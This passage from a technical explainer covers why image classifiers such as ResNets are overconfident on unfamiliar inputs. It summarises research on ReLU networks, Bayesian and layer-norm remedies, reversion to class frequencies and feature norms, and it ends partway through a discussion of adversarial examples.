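More training on photographs doesn't necessarily help either. They repeated the second presentation with ResNeXt-101, a much larger network first trained on Instagram pictures. Without a trained pattern, it beat ResNet-18 on all eleven other datasets, including flowers and satellite images, but its accuracy on house numbers was 56.5%, compared with 72.3% for ResNet-18.

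The size of the image within the input also matters. Leaving the house numbers at their original size lowered ResNet-18's score by 10 to 22 points. Small images are commonly presented this way. For example, *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (2021) describes filling the space around MNIST digits with zeros. A result for "digits on an ImageNet network" can therefore depend heavily on how the images were sized, which is separate from the network.

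Li, Ansari and colleagues did not apply their formula to an untrained ResNet-18, so it is unclear how much of the 51% to 72% comes from features the network learned from photographs. Englert and Lazić's results show that the outputs of a network with random weights retain plenty of information about a digit, and a fitted formula might extract some of it. The same test on MNIST would also be useful, because handwritten digits, unlike house numbers, are not cut from photographs.

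### When digits are on the label list

Unlike these networks, image-text models have no label list fixed during training. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. One of its two parts turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. The user writes the class names, such as "a handwritten seven" or "a truck". The logit for a class is the similarity between the image's list and the class name's list, multiplied by a constant.

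When the ten digits are on the list of labels, an image of a 7 has a correct label, so accuracy is a sensible measure again. The ResNeXt result suggests that CLIP's general ability with photographs doesn't guarantee it will do well on digits. Li, Ansari and colleagues also applied their method to CLIP, with 16 labelled examples per class, and reached an average accuracy of 77.2% over eleven datasets. These datasets include aircraft, food and textures but no digits, so the average doesn't show how well CLIP can read digits.

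Whether digits are out-of-distribution for a model trained on photographs depends partly on what the photographs contain. CIFAR-10 has no class that would normally show a numeral, but ImageNet has classes for digital clocks, odometers and scoreboards. An ImageNet network may well have learned to detect numerals, though it has no labels for individual numerals. A collection of captioned pictures from the web very probably contains digits together with their names.

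The answer also depends on whether any of the classifier's labels fits a digit. Sehwag and colleagues tested a commercial content-moderation model from Clarifai, which sorted images into "safe", "suggestive", "explicit", "gore" and "drugs". It labelled all ten of their unmodified MNIST digits "safe", as well as ten Fashion-MNIST images and ten images of noise. The model may never have been trained on such images, but it is hard to call "safe" a wrong label for a handwritten digit.

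Image-text models can still give a digit an unrelated label, because users can leave digits off the list of class names. If the only names are "cat" and "dog", CLIP applies a softmax to its two similarity scores, as other classifiers do to their logits, and labels a handwritten 7 as a cat or a dog with at least 50% confidence.

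## Why can confidence be high on images unlike the training data?

A classifier assigns high confidence to an unfamiliar image whenever the top logit is much larger than the others. This can happen because the image shares features with one of the classes the classifier was trained on. In many networks, the gap between the top logit and the others also grows as the pixel values increase, whatever the image shows.

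### Features shared with a known class

Training adjusts a network's weights to separate the classes on its label list. It doesn't reward the network for detecting features that don't help with that task. Li and colleagues give the example of a model trained only to tell trucks from cars. A dog is neither, but the model may confidently label it a truck if the dog shares some of the features that distinguish trucks from cars.

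In an invented version of this example, a network reduces each picture to two measurements, one for how boxy the outline is and one for fur. Trucks typically score 3 for boxiness and cars −3. Every vehicle scores 0 for fur, so changing the weight on fur would not change any prediction during training, and the weight stays where it started, say at zero. The gap between the "truck" and "car" logits is then just the boxiness score. With two classes and a gap of size g, the confidence is

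1 / (1 + exp(−g)).

The decision boundary is the line where boxiness is 0 and both labels get 50%.

| Picture | Boxiness | Fur | Distance from the nearest typical vehicle | Distance from the boundary | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical truck | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 95% |
| Dog with a boxy outline | 3 | 100 | 100 | 3 | 95% |
| Unusually boxy truck | 8 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 99.97% |
| Vehicle between a car and a truck | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 50% |
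| Dog with an in-between outline | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% |

Confidence depends on an image's distance from the boundary, not its distance from the training data. The boxy dog is very unlike any vehicle, but only in a direction parallel to the boundary, so the difference does not lower the confidence. Wang and colleagues illustrated the same situation with squares and circles. They noted that a two-dimensional drawing might not apply to real images and large networks, but thought their results on Omniglot characters suggested that it does.

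Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it reached 95% accuracy. They then gave it dogs and plotted the features from its second-to-last layer along the two directions in which they varied most. The dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats. A detector that measured how far each image's features were from those of the nearest class had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. The last layer computes the logits from these features alone, so a dog with the same features as a cat gets the same confidence.

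Labelling a dog as a cat is a milder error than labelling it as a truck, since cats and dogs look alike to people too. More surprisingly, when networks trained on ImageNet were given pictures of striped textures, their confidence was indistinguishable from their confidence on familiar images. Part of the reason may be that ImageNet has striped classes such as zebras and tigers.

Larger networks learn more features, which should make such overlaps rarer. To measure the remaining overlap, Li and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, though a real detector would not have the unfamiliar images to train on. On a difficult set of unfamiliar photographs, the classifier's AUROC was still more than five points short of perfect, even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data. A nonlinear classifier might have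 done somewhat better.

### Why a ReLU network is linear in pieces

A shared feature can raise confidence on an image of ordinary brightness. Hein and colleagues proved that in a large family of networks, confidence also rises towards 100% when the input values become large enough. Their proof relies on the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Many image classifiers apply it after most of their layers.

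A tiny network shows what this does. Its input is a single number x, it has two hidden units, and the gap between its two logits is

2 · max(0, x − 1) − max(0, 2 − x).

Below x = 1, only the second unit is active and the gap is x − 2. Between 1 and 2, both units are active and the gap is 3x − 4. Above 2, only the first unit is active and the gap is 2x − 2. The graph of the gap has three straight pieces, and the last one keeps the same slope however large x gets.

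Real networks work the same way in more dimensions. Each hidden unit is either active or inactive for a given image, so a network with N hidden units has at most 2 to the power N patterns of activity. For a fixed pattern, each ReLU multiplies its input by either 1 or 0. The whole network then reduces to an affine function, meaning weighted sums plus constants:

f(x) = Vx + a.

Here f(x) is the list of logits, V has one row of weights for each class, and a holds the constant offsets. V and a differ between patterns, but there are only finitely many patterns.

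The images that produce a given pattern form a region of input space. Each hidden unit adds one linear condition, which cuts the space along a flat surface and keeps one side. The resulting region is convex, so a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Convolutional layers, residual shortcuts, and average and max pooling preserve this piecewise structure.

### Why confidence tends to 100% along a ray

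Multiplying all the pixel values of an image x by a growing number α moves the image along a ray that starts at the origin, an all-black image, and passes through x. By Hein and colleagues' Theorem 3.1, if no region's V has two identical rows, then for almost every x the softmax output of some class k at αx tends to 1 as α grows.

The proof has four steps.

1. The ray eventually stays in one region. If it kept changing regions forever, it would have to leave some region and later return to it, since there are finitely many. But regions are convex, so the stretch of the ray between the two visits would lie inside the region it had supposedly left.
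2. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ is the class's row of V. Each logit is now a straight-line function of α.
3. One class has the largest slope vₖ · x. Two classes with different rows have equal slopes only if x lies on a particular flat surface. There are finitely many such surfaces, and together they have zero volume, hence "almost every x".
4. The gap between the class with the largest slope and any other class is α times a positive number, plus a constant, so it grows without limit. The softmax output of the leading class is 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−gap) over the other classes). Every term in the sum tends to 0, so the output tends to 1.

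The condition on the rows is mild. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it unless the network's output is constant.

In the simplest case, a two-class network without bias terms, multiplying the input by α also multiplies both logits by α. If the two logits for an image differ by 0.5, the network's confidence is 62%. Multiplying the input by ten raises the difference to 5 and the confidence to 99.3%, although the scaled image contains no new evidence for either class.

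If a network has offsets, confidence can fall before it rises. In the tiny network above, x = 1 gives a gap of −1 and a confidence of 73% in the second class. At x = 4/3, the two classes are tied. At x = 5, the gap is 8 and the confidence in the first class is 99.97%. The theorem guarantees high confidence only when α is large enough, and it puts no limit on how large that may be.

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the result to inputs where one value, such as a single pixel, grows while the rest stay fixed. Their version requires the growing value to affect every logit in the final region, and to affect each by a different amount. The first condition can fail where a decision boundary runs parallel to the direction of growth. In a toy dataset with two measurements, about 6.3% of the points they plotted lay in a region where it failed.

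### Networks that become uncertain far from the data

High confidence far from the data is not a property of all classifiers. In a radial-basis-function (RBF) network, each logit is a sum over the training images:

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²).

Here ‖x − xₗ‖ is the distance between the new image and training image xₗ, αₖₗ is a learned weight, and γ sets how quickly that training image's influence fades with distance. Far from all the training images, every exponential is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K.

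In Theorem 3.2, Hein and colleagues calculated how far is far enough. Let A be the largest total difference between any two classes' weights. Every class's probability is within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training image satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε)).

With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 20, every class gets a probability between 9% and 11% once r exceeds about 2.3. Here, distance from the data directly limits confidence, unlike in the truck-or-car network.

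*Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) gives ReLU networks a similar guarantee. The method mixes the softmax output with equal probabilities for all classes. Two density estimates, one for the training images and one for a broad collection of other images, determine how much of each goes into the mix. Both estimates are sums of bell curves, and the guarantee requires the curves for the other images to be wider. Far from the training images, the narrower curves fall off faster, so the output approaches equal probabilities.

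Neither guarantee rules out high confidence on an unfamiliar image that is close to the training data, where closeness is measured using pixel values. Meinke and Hein point out that ordinary pixel-by-pixel distance is a relatively poor measure of how different two images are, and they use a version adapted to the data.

### What happens when pixels have limits

The ReLU theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values have a maximum. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, an image whose brightest pixel is 0.5 can only double in brightness before that pixel reaches 1. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem therefore does not directly apply to images.

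To test how much scaling a trained network needs, they generated images of uniform noise and searched for the smallest factor that raised the confidence on each to 99.9%, ignoring the pixel limits. They then reduced any pixel value above 1 to 1, the maximum allowed, and counted how many images still had a confidence above 95%. The last row of the table follows from the median factor, since noise values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

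| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median factor needed for 99.9% confidence | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Clipped images with confidence above 95% | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Values that clipping changes, at the median factor | 33% | 96% | 88% | 90% |

Hein and colleagues also scaled up noise for networks they had trained to have low confidence on noise. These networks still reached 99.9% confidence once the noise was scaled up enough, as the theorem predicts. The factor needed stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100 but rose to about 3 × 10¹⁵ for MNIST.

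The clipping results show that valid images can get very high confidence, but they are weak evidence that growth along a ray is the cause. If an image's size is its distance from the all-black image, a noise image with CIFAR-10 dimensions typically has a size of about 32, and multiplying it by 8.1 raises that to about 259. The largest valid image, which is all white, has a size of only 55. Clipping brings the scaled noise back within that limit but moves it off the ray, leaving an almost white image with scattered darker specks. The theorem doesn't cover such an image. The classifier's high confidence may come from features the image shares with a known class, such as large bright areas, though the experiment doesn't test this.

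Growth is a more plausible explanation for MNIST. The noise has a typical size of about 16, or 24 after scaling by 1.5, which is still below the 28 of an all-white image. Even so, we can learn little from scaled noise about images from other datasets. The MNIST network that needed so little scaling had a mean confidence of only 49% on grey CIFAR-10 photographs.

### Why temperature scaling does not remove the effect

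Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides every logit by a fixed number, the temperature, before the softmax. In the two-class example, a temperature of 10 reduces the gap from 5 back to 0.5 and lowers the confidence from 99.3% to 62%. But scaling the input by another factor of ten restores the gap of 5. A fixed temperature can't keep confidence low, because the gap grows without limit as the input is scaled up.

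Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, measured this on noise images multiplied by 2,000. They also tested several Bayesian methods, which replace a network's single set of weights with a probability distribution over possible weights and average the predictions. The table shows one method that does this for only the last layer and one that does it for all layers. Another all-layer method gave similar results, except for the MNIST network, whose confidence was 84.9%.

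| Network | Ordinary | With temperature scaling | Bayesian last layer | Bayesian in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% |
| SVHN | 98.7% | 98.4% | 27.5% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 98.4% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 5.9% | 37.1% |

Temperature scaling made almost no difference to the mean confidence on this noise. For the network trained on MNIST, it raised the confidence on ordinary Fashion-MNIST images from 66% to 75%. Researchers choose the temperature using images like the training data. The MNIST network was apparently slightly underconfident on those, so the best temperature was below 1, which widened the gaps between the class scores.

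### What averaging over weights changes

For two classes, Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a Bayesian last layer keeps the confidence below a fixed limit. Let m be the average logit gap over the possible weights and s its standard deviation. The averaged prediction is approximately what an ordinary network would give for a gap of

m / √(1 + πs²/8).

Far from the data, m and s both grow in proportion to the input, so the ratio levels off. If m and s are both 0.5, the confidence is 62%, the same as without averaging. Scaling the input tenfold makes both 5 and raises the confidence to 82%. Scaling it a hundredfold raises the confidence to 83%, and scaling it more barely raises it further.

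The proof covers only two classes. Kristiadi and colleagues concluded that all the Bayesian methods perform well on far-away noise in their multi-class tests, but the MNIST network with a Bayesian last layer is a clear exception. Its confidence on the noise was 99.9%, and its AUROC was 9.6%, which means it was usually more confident on noise than on real digits.

The value at which confidence levels off is also arbitrary and may be high. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds a random component whose variance grows with the cube of the input's size. The standard deviation then grows faster than the average gap, so the ratio of the gap to the standard deviation falls to zero and the probabilities become equal.

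Ulmer and Cinà found a related limit for ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks. Far enough from the training data, each network usually puts nearly all its probability on one class. If four of five networks predict "truck" and one predicts "car", the average stays at about 80% for "truck" however much farther the input moves. The ensemble's uncertainty therefore depends on how much its networks disagree and stops increasing with distance.

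Averaging over weights helps less when unfamiliar images share features with the training images. Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian last layer to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks from the features of an ImageNet network. As they added training data, the range of plausible weights narrowed and the layer became worse at detecting unfamiliar images, with its performance approaching that of an ordinary layer. More data make the weights more certain but do not separate images whose features match, such as a dog with the features of a truck.

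### Other architectures

Some networks avoid this unlimited growth because they use layer normalisation, which takes a layer's outputs for one image, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. If all the outputs become ten times larger, so does the standard deviation, and the factor cancels. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) points out that the logits of such a network stay bounded, so its confidence cannot tend to 100%. Batch normalisation doesn't have this effect, because its recorded values stay the same however large the new input is.

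A bounded logit gap can still be large. With two classes, a gap of 10 already gives a confidence of 99.995%.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved a stronger result for infinitely wide networks that predict a number instead of a class. If the network has at least one layer normalisation, its expected output after training stays within a fixed bound for any input, whereas without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. In small experiments with two layers of 128 units, the ordinary ReLU network continued its last trend in a straight line beyond the data, while the normalised versions quickly levelled off. The guarantee depends on how training proceeds, because Ziomek and colleagues also showed that networks with layer normalisation can have weights that fit the training data equally well but give arbitrarily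 large outputs elsewhere.

Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results hold for GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. The two functions are almost identical for large inputs, so confidence probably grows similarly. But the proof above relies on the network having finitely many affine regions, and a GELU network doesn't have them.

Rashid and colleagues stopped the original classes from becoming arbitrarily confident by adding an "unfamiliar" class, whose logit is a positively weighted sum of the squared features from the second-to-last layer. When the features grow tenfold, the ordinary logits grow about tenfold and the new one about a hundredfold, so the new logit eventually becomes the largest. They compared this detector with several others on noise multiplied by 10,000 and on six more typical test sets (four image datasets and two kinds of noise). One of the others uses outlier exposure,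 which trains a network to give all classes equal probability on a collection of unrelated images. Another fits bell curves to an ordinary network's features and rejects images whose features have low density under those curves. The table gives the false-positive rates of the new detector and three of the others when each accepts 95% of familiar images.

| Detector | MNIST, scaled noise | MNIST, ordinary test sets | CIFAR-10, scaled noise | CIFAR-10, ordinary test sets |
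|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 100% | 10.9% | 100% | 51.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 56.6% | 5.5% | 100% | 11.7% |
| Density of features | 0% | 47.7% | 0% | 38.0% |
| Extra class with squared features | 0% | 6.6% | 0% | 6.0% |

Success on scaled noise does not predict success on the ordinary test sets. On MNIST, the density detector rejected all the scaled noise but let through more than four times as many ordinary unfamiliar images as plain softmax confidence did. Outlier exposure failed completely on scaled noise for CIFAR-10 but cut the false-positive rate on the ordinary sets from 51.1% to 11.7%. The unlimited growth described by the ReLU theorem does occur, but correcting it is neither necessary nor sufficient for lowering confidence on images from another dataset.

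## Why is confidence often lower than on familiar images?

Hein and colleagues tested their four ordinary networks on sets of unfamiliar images, in 19 combinations of network and image set, not counting images altered by an attack. In all 19, mean confidence was lower than on the network's own test images. The theorem about ReLU networks gives no reason to expect this. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They argue that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions tend to move towards one fixed answer, roughly the best one possible without using the input.

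### The best answer without looking at the image

Suppose a classifier had to give every image the same probabilities. The optimal constant solution is the choice that minimises the average training loss:

f* = the f that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ).

Here N is the number of training examples, yᵢ is the correct label of example i, and L is the loss. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If class k makes up a share pₖ of the training labels and the classifier gives it probability qₖ for every image, the average loss is −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ. The average is lowest when every qₖ equals pₖ, so the optimal constant solution is the list of class frequencies.

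With ten equally common classes, always giving each class a probability of 10% results in an average cross-entropy loss of 2.30. Always giving one class 91% and the others 1% each results in an average loss of 4.15, because the correct class gets only 1% nine times out of ten. A CIFAR-10 network that reverted completely to the constant prediction with the lowest average loss would therefore have a confidence of 10%.

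Reverting to the class frequencies in the training labels lowers confidence only if no class dominates them. If 90% of the scans used to train a two-class medical network showed healthy patients, complete reversion would make it label every unfamiliar image "healthy" with 90% confidence.

### Eight datasets and three losses

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested each on data that differed from its training set.

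| Training data | Test data | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Artificially corrupted photographs | Class |
| ImageNet (200 classes) | Sketches and other renditions | Class |
| OfficeHome product pictures | Photographs, clip art and art | Class |
| BREEDS (two datasets) | Different subclasses of the same classes | Class |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users | Class |
| SkinLesionPixels | Skin images from other countries | Number |
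| UTKFace | Blurred faces | Age |

A second, simpler model, trained to distinguish training inputs from test inputs, was used to score how different the test data were from the training data. For images, this model was a linear classifier on features from an ImageNet network. The score is the average probability it gave test inputs of coming from the test set. A score of 0.5 means it could not distinguish the two sets, and 1 means it separated them perfectly.

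A high score doesn't always mean the test data are hard to classify. If a test set contained only the red cars from a training set of cars in all colours, the discriminator could pick them out by colour, but the classifier would probably classify them well. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

For classifiers, they measured the distance from the optimal constant solution with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ), where p is now the network's prediction and q the list of class frequencies. They calculated the divergence for each input and then averaged the results. Averaging the predictions first could be misleading, because ten predictions that are each certain of a different class average out to 10% per class. That looks like complete reversion, even though each prediction is as far from the constant solution as it can be.

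Predictions were generally closer to the optimal constant solution for datasets with higher discriminator scores. This pattern held for image and text networks and for all three losses. The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the others. Kang and colleagues kept only misclassified reviews to make the shift larger, and networks tend to be less confident about inputs they misclassify, even familiar ones.

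The other two losses help rule out a simpler explanation, that unfamiliar inputs just make every output smaller. In a classifier with balanced classes, reversion looks the same as all the logits getting smaller. But the networks that predicted numbers also predicted a standard deviation, a measure of how far off the answer might be. On unfamiliar inputs, this value grew towards the large spread of the training labels as a whole, whereas it would have shrunk if every output had become smaller.

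The third loss trained networks to predict rewards: +1 for choosing the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class earns an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best response to give every image, if it must be the same one, is to abstain. As photographs of cars became noisier, the reward network abstained more often. Ordinary classifiers almost never abstained in the same task, because abstaining was never the correct answer in their training data.

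### Why the features shrink

Each layer multiplies its input features by a matrix of weights and adds constants called bias terms. The matrix responds strongly to some directions in feature space and weakly or not at all to others. Training shapes it to respond to the directions in which the features of familiar images lie.

Suppose a layer receives three features, passes on the first two unchanged and gives the third zero weight. A familiar image has the features (3, 4, 0), and an unfamiliar one has (0.9, 1.2, 4.77). Both have a length (the square root of the sum of squares) of 5. After the layer, the familiar image's features still have a length of 5, but the unfamiliar image's length falls to 1.5, or 30% of what it was. The loss can also build up over several layers, and three layers that each keep 67% of the length leave about 30%.

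When a network's features shrink, the part of each logit that depends on the image shrinks in proportion. Suppose a ten-class network produces a logit of 8 for one class and 0 for the other nine, and its bias terms favour no class. Its confidence is 99.7%. If the features shrink to 30% of their original size, the gap between the logits falls to 2.4 and the confidence to about 55%. If they shrink to 10%, the gap is 0.8 and the confidence is about 20%. If they vanish, only the bias terms remain and every class gets 10%.

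Kang and colleagues checked each part of this account on rotated MNIST digits and noisy CIFAR-10 photographs. As the images became less like the training images, the product of the features and weights in the later layers became smaller. A smaller share of the features' length also lay in the directions to which the weights respond most strongly. When they set the features at one of the last layers to zero, the network's output was close to the optimal constant solution. The trends were similar on ImageNet, and in networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

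Confidence falls only if the features the network uses become weaker in absolute terms, not just as a share of all the features. In the earlier truck-or-car example, only a tiny share of the length of the boxy dog's feature vector lay in the direction the network used, but the dog was as boxy as a typical truck, so the network classified it with the same confidence.

Shrinkage of this size could explain some of the results on digits. The MNIST network that Hein and colleagues trained had a mean confidence of 99.1% on digits and 49.2% on grey photographs. For a single image whose other nine logits are equal, the top logit would lead them by about 6.9 at the first confidence and 2.2 at the second, which is 31% of the first lead. This comparison is rough because mean confidence isn't the confidence of a typical image, and Hein and colleagues did not measure the features.

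Kang and colleagues also mathematically analysed a simplified case, a two-class ReLU network trained by an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. When such a network is very deep and wide, each weight matrix responds almost only to a single direction. If an image's features at any layer almost entirely miss that direction, the final output is small. The experiments support the hypothesis that unfamiliar images miss it, but the proof doesn't establish this.

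In the simplified network, the bias term depends only on the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. It matches the optimal constant solution if those examples have about the same mix of classes as the whole training set.

### Changing an image's structure and turning up its brightness

Shrinking features are consistent with the theorem that confidence tends to 100% along a ray, because the two results concern different changes to an image. The theorem covers multiplying all the pixel values by a growing number, which keeps the pattern the same. Kang and colleagues changed the pattern but kept the pixel values in their usual range, and their mathematical analysis limits the size of the input.

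Both effects can occur in the same network. Suppose an unfamiliar pattern reduces the logit gap from 8 to 0.8. With ten classes, this gives a confidence of 20%. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying every pixel value by ten returns the gap to 8 and the confidence to 99.7%.

According to *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020), unfamiliar inputs end up close to a single point in a trained network's feature space if they are limited in size. One of its examples is a network trained on celebrity faces and tested on ImageNet photographs.

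Pixel limits keep real images from going far along a ray. On the CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues, noise had to be scaled up by a median factor of 8.1. Scaling by that much would push any image with a pixel brighter than about 12% of the maximum outside the allowed range. Ordinary photographs have brighter pixels than that, so the network's behavior at normal brightness matters far more for images from another dataset. This argument is weaker for the MNIST network, where noise needed a factor of only 1.5.

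### Noise that gets more confidence than classrooms

In the results of Hein and colleagues, confidence doesn't simply fall as images become stranger. If it did, pure noise would get the lowest confidence.

| Network | Own test images | Other image datasets | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 49.2–82.1% | 46.3% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.2–73.2% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 73.8–80.0% | 82.5% |
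| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 53.1–59.2% | 61.4% |

The two networks trained on digits were least confident on noise, though the difference was negligible for the SVHN network. The two trained on photographs were more confident on noise than on any other unfamiliar images. The CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence was 82.5% on noise and 73.8% on photographs of classrooms, even though the photographs, unlike noise, contain objects, edges and ordinary lighting.

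This doesn't directly refute Kang and colleagues, because their score can't rank classrooms against noise. A discriminator would probably tell both from CIFAR-10 photographs almost perfectly, so both would score close to 1. The noise also differed, since Kang and colleagues added it to photographs of cars, whereas Hein and colleagues used blurred noise alone. Still, people would call noise much stranger than a classroom, and the rule gives the wrong order for these two networks.

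Another CIFAR-10 result is harder to reconcile with reversion. The network that Sehwag and colleagues tested gave one class an average probability of 97% on Gaussian noise. Its predictions did become nearly constant, but not at 10% for each class. Predictions can therefore converge on values far from the class frequencies.

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. The first is MNIST digits altered by the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack. The discriminator rated these images as more unusual than ordinary test digits, yet the network's predictions were further from the optimal constant solution, and the features were larger throughout the network. The attack may have changed the pixels so that the features align more closely with the weights.

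A network that gives low confidence on typical noise can still give high confidence on similar noise. When Hein and colleagues altered noise images to maximise confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean confidence of each of the four ordinary networks rose to 100.0%.

The second exception occurred without an attacker, in the network trained to estimate age from faces. Its predictions moved towards the optimal constant solution when the faces were blurred, but away from it when Kang and colleagues added impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the image. The features grew, and the estimated ages rose. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, this is another example of how a resemblance to the training data can outweigh the general tendency of features to shrink on unfamiliar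 images.

These experiments also differ from giving digits to a network trained on photographs, because most of the tests by Kang and colleagues keep the same set of labels. For example, a sketch of a dog is still labeled "dog", and a blurred face keeps its age label. They assume that the relation between input and label stays the same, and they note that their distance measure is informative only if the datasets have a similar mix of labels. The mechanism doesn't require a correct label, since a network never receives one when it makes a prediction. But the evidence that shrinking depends on how different the data are comes mainly from tests that change the appearance of images, not from tests with new classes.

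### Do unfamiliar images have smaller features?

*Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Chai and colleagues, 2023) describes the feature norm, the length of the features just before the last layer, as often higher for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. Training is a likely reason. Once the network classifies a training image correctly, making the image's features longer widens the gap between the correct class's logit and the others, which lowers the loss further. With ten classes, widening the gap from 4 to 8 cuts the loss from 0.15 to 0.003. Ordinary training doesn't reward long features on images outside the training set. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) gives a similar explanation but adds that unfamiliar images can still activate a network's filters.

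*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that the pattern is not general. In a range of ImageNet networks, unfamiliar photographs from the NINCO dataset often had larger feature norms than ImageNet images, while noise tended to have small norms. Müller and Hein say that the earlier observations come mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time. In most of the networks whose norms they plotted, the norms also varied strongly between and within ImageNet classes, so a small norm doesn't reliably mark an image as unfamiliar.

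Longer features do not have to mean higher confidence. A class's logit is

‖wₖ‖ · ‖z‖ · cos θₖ + bₖ,

where ‖wₖ‖ is the length of the class's list of weights, ‖z‖ is the length of the image's features, θₖ is the angle between the two lists, and bₖ is the bias. If an unfamiliar image has features that are 20% longer but the cosine is half as large, the part that depends on the image falls to 60%. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) separates length from direction in the same way. It points out that a perfect picture of a cat might look unusual just because its features are exceptionally long.

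Confidence tends to be lower on NINCO photographs than on ImageNet images. When Müller and Hein set thresholds on softmax confidence that kept 95% of ImageNet images, an average of 58.9% of NINCO photographs passed across 44 networks. If confidence were distributed the same way on both sets, 95% would have passed. The features of NINCO photographs are often longer than those of ImageNet images, so shorter features can't be the general reason for the lower confidence. A poorer match in direction is a more likely reason.

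This also limits how far the finding applies to the account by Kang and colleagues, who measured features after multiplying them by the weights. A long feature vector can still become small after that multiplication if it points in the wrong direction, so their account depends more on alignment with the weights than on the vector's original length. Repeating their layer-by-layer measurements on NINCO photographs in the networks that Müller and Hein used would show whether the account holds there, but nobody seems to have done this.

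### Familiar features that are missing

According to the familiarity hypothesis, a standard classifier gives novel objects low scores mainly because they lack features it has learned, not because it detects anything new. For example, a network trained on vehicles may have learned features for wheels, windscreens and headlights. A giraffe activates few of them, so no class gets a high logit, even if the network has no feature for long necks.

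If this is right, confidence should also fall on familiar objects that are partly hidden. A truck behind a hedge shows fewer truck features, even though trucks are on the label list. But in a picture of a giraffe next to a truck, all the truck features are present and confidence can stay high.

By the same reasoning, a classifier should be highly confident on new classes that closely resemble old ones. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap". It arranges new classes by their distance from the training classes in a tree of categories, from one step to seven, to test how similarity affects the errors. By this account, confidence depends on how many useful features an image shares with the training classes. That would help explain why a classifier can be more confident on a house number or a patch of noise than on a classroom, though nobody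 has shown which features are responsible in those cases.

An image can also contain new features alongside familiar ones. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that methods that rely only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies made up of new ones. Its proposed method also detects parts of the input that the familiar features don't explain, and it missed fewer anomalies as a result.

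Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) suggest in *COSTARR* that the network has some of the missing information but loses it in the last step. Under their attenuation hypothesis, small weights help tell the known classes apart but also suppress features that could reveal an unknown class. The fur score in the truck-or-car example is an extreme case, because its weight of zero removes it from the logits.

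They built a detector that uses the features both before and after multiplication by the weights. They tested the two parts separately and found that both were essential to its performance. This supports the idea that the weights discard useful information. But the detector can only detect differences that exist before the last layer, so it would probably struggle with the dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment, whose features at that point already overlapped almost entirely with those of cats.

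## Is a confident wrong label on another dataset's image an adversarial example?

If a digit network labels a photograph of a frog a 2 with 99% confidence, whether the photograph is an adversarial example depends on the definition. The error looks much like one caused by an adversarial example, an image that someone has deliberately altered or built to make a model err. The original definitions exclude the photograph because nobody altered it and the network had no correct label to give it. A later, broader definition includes it if somebody chose it to fool the network.

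### Four cases

The cases differ in whether the starting image was in-distribution and whether anyone optimised its pixel values to make the network give a wrong label. The examples below use the frog and a handwritten 7 that the network labels correctly.

| Case | Starting image | Optimised against the network? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial example | In-distribution | Yes | The 7, slightly altered so that the network labels it 3 |
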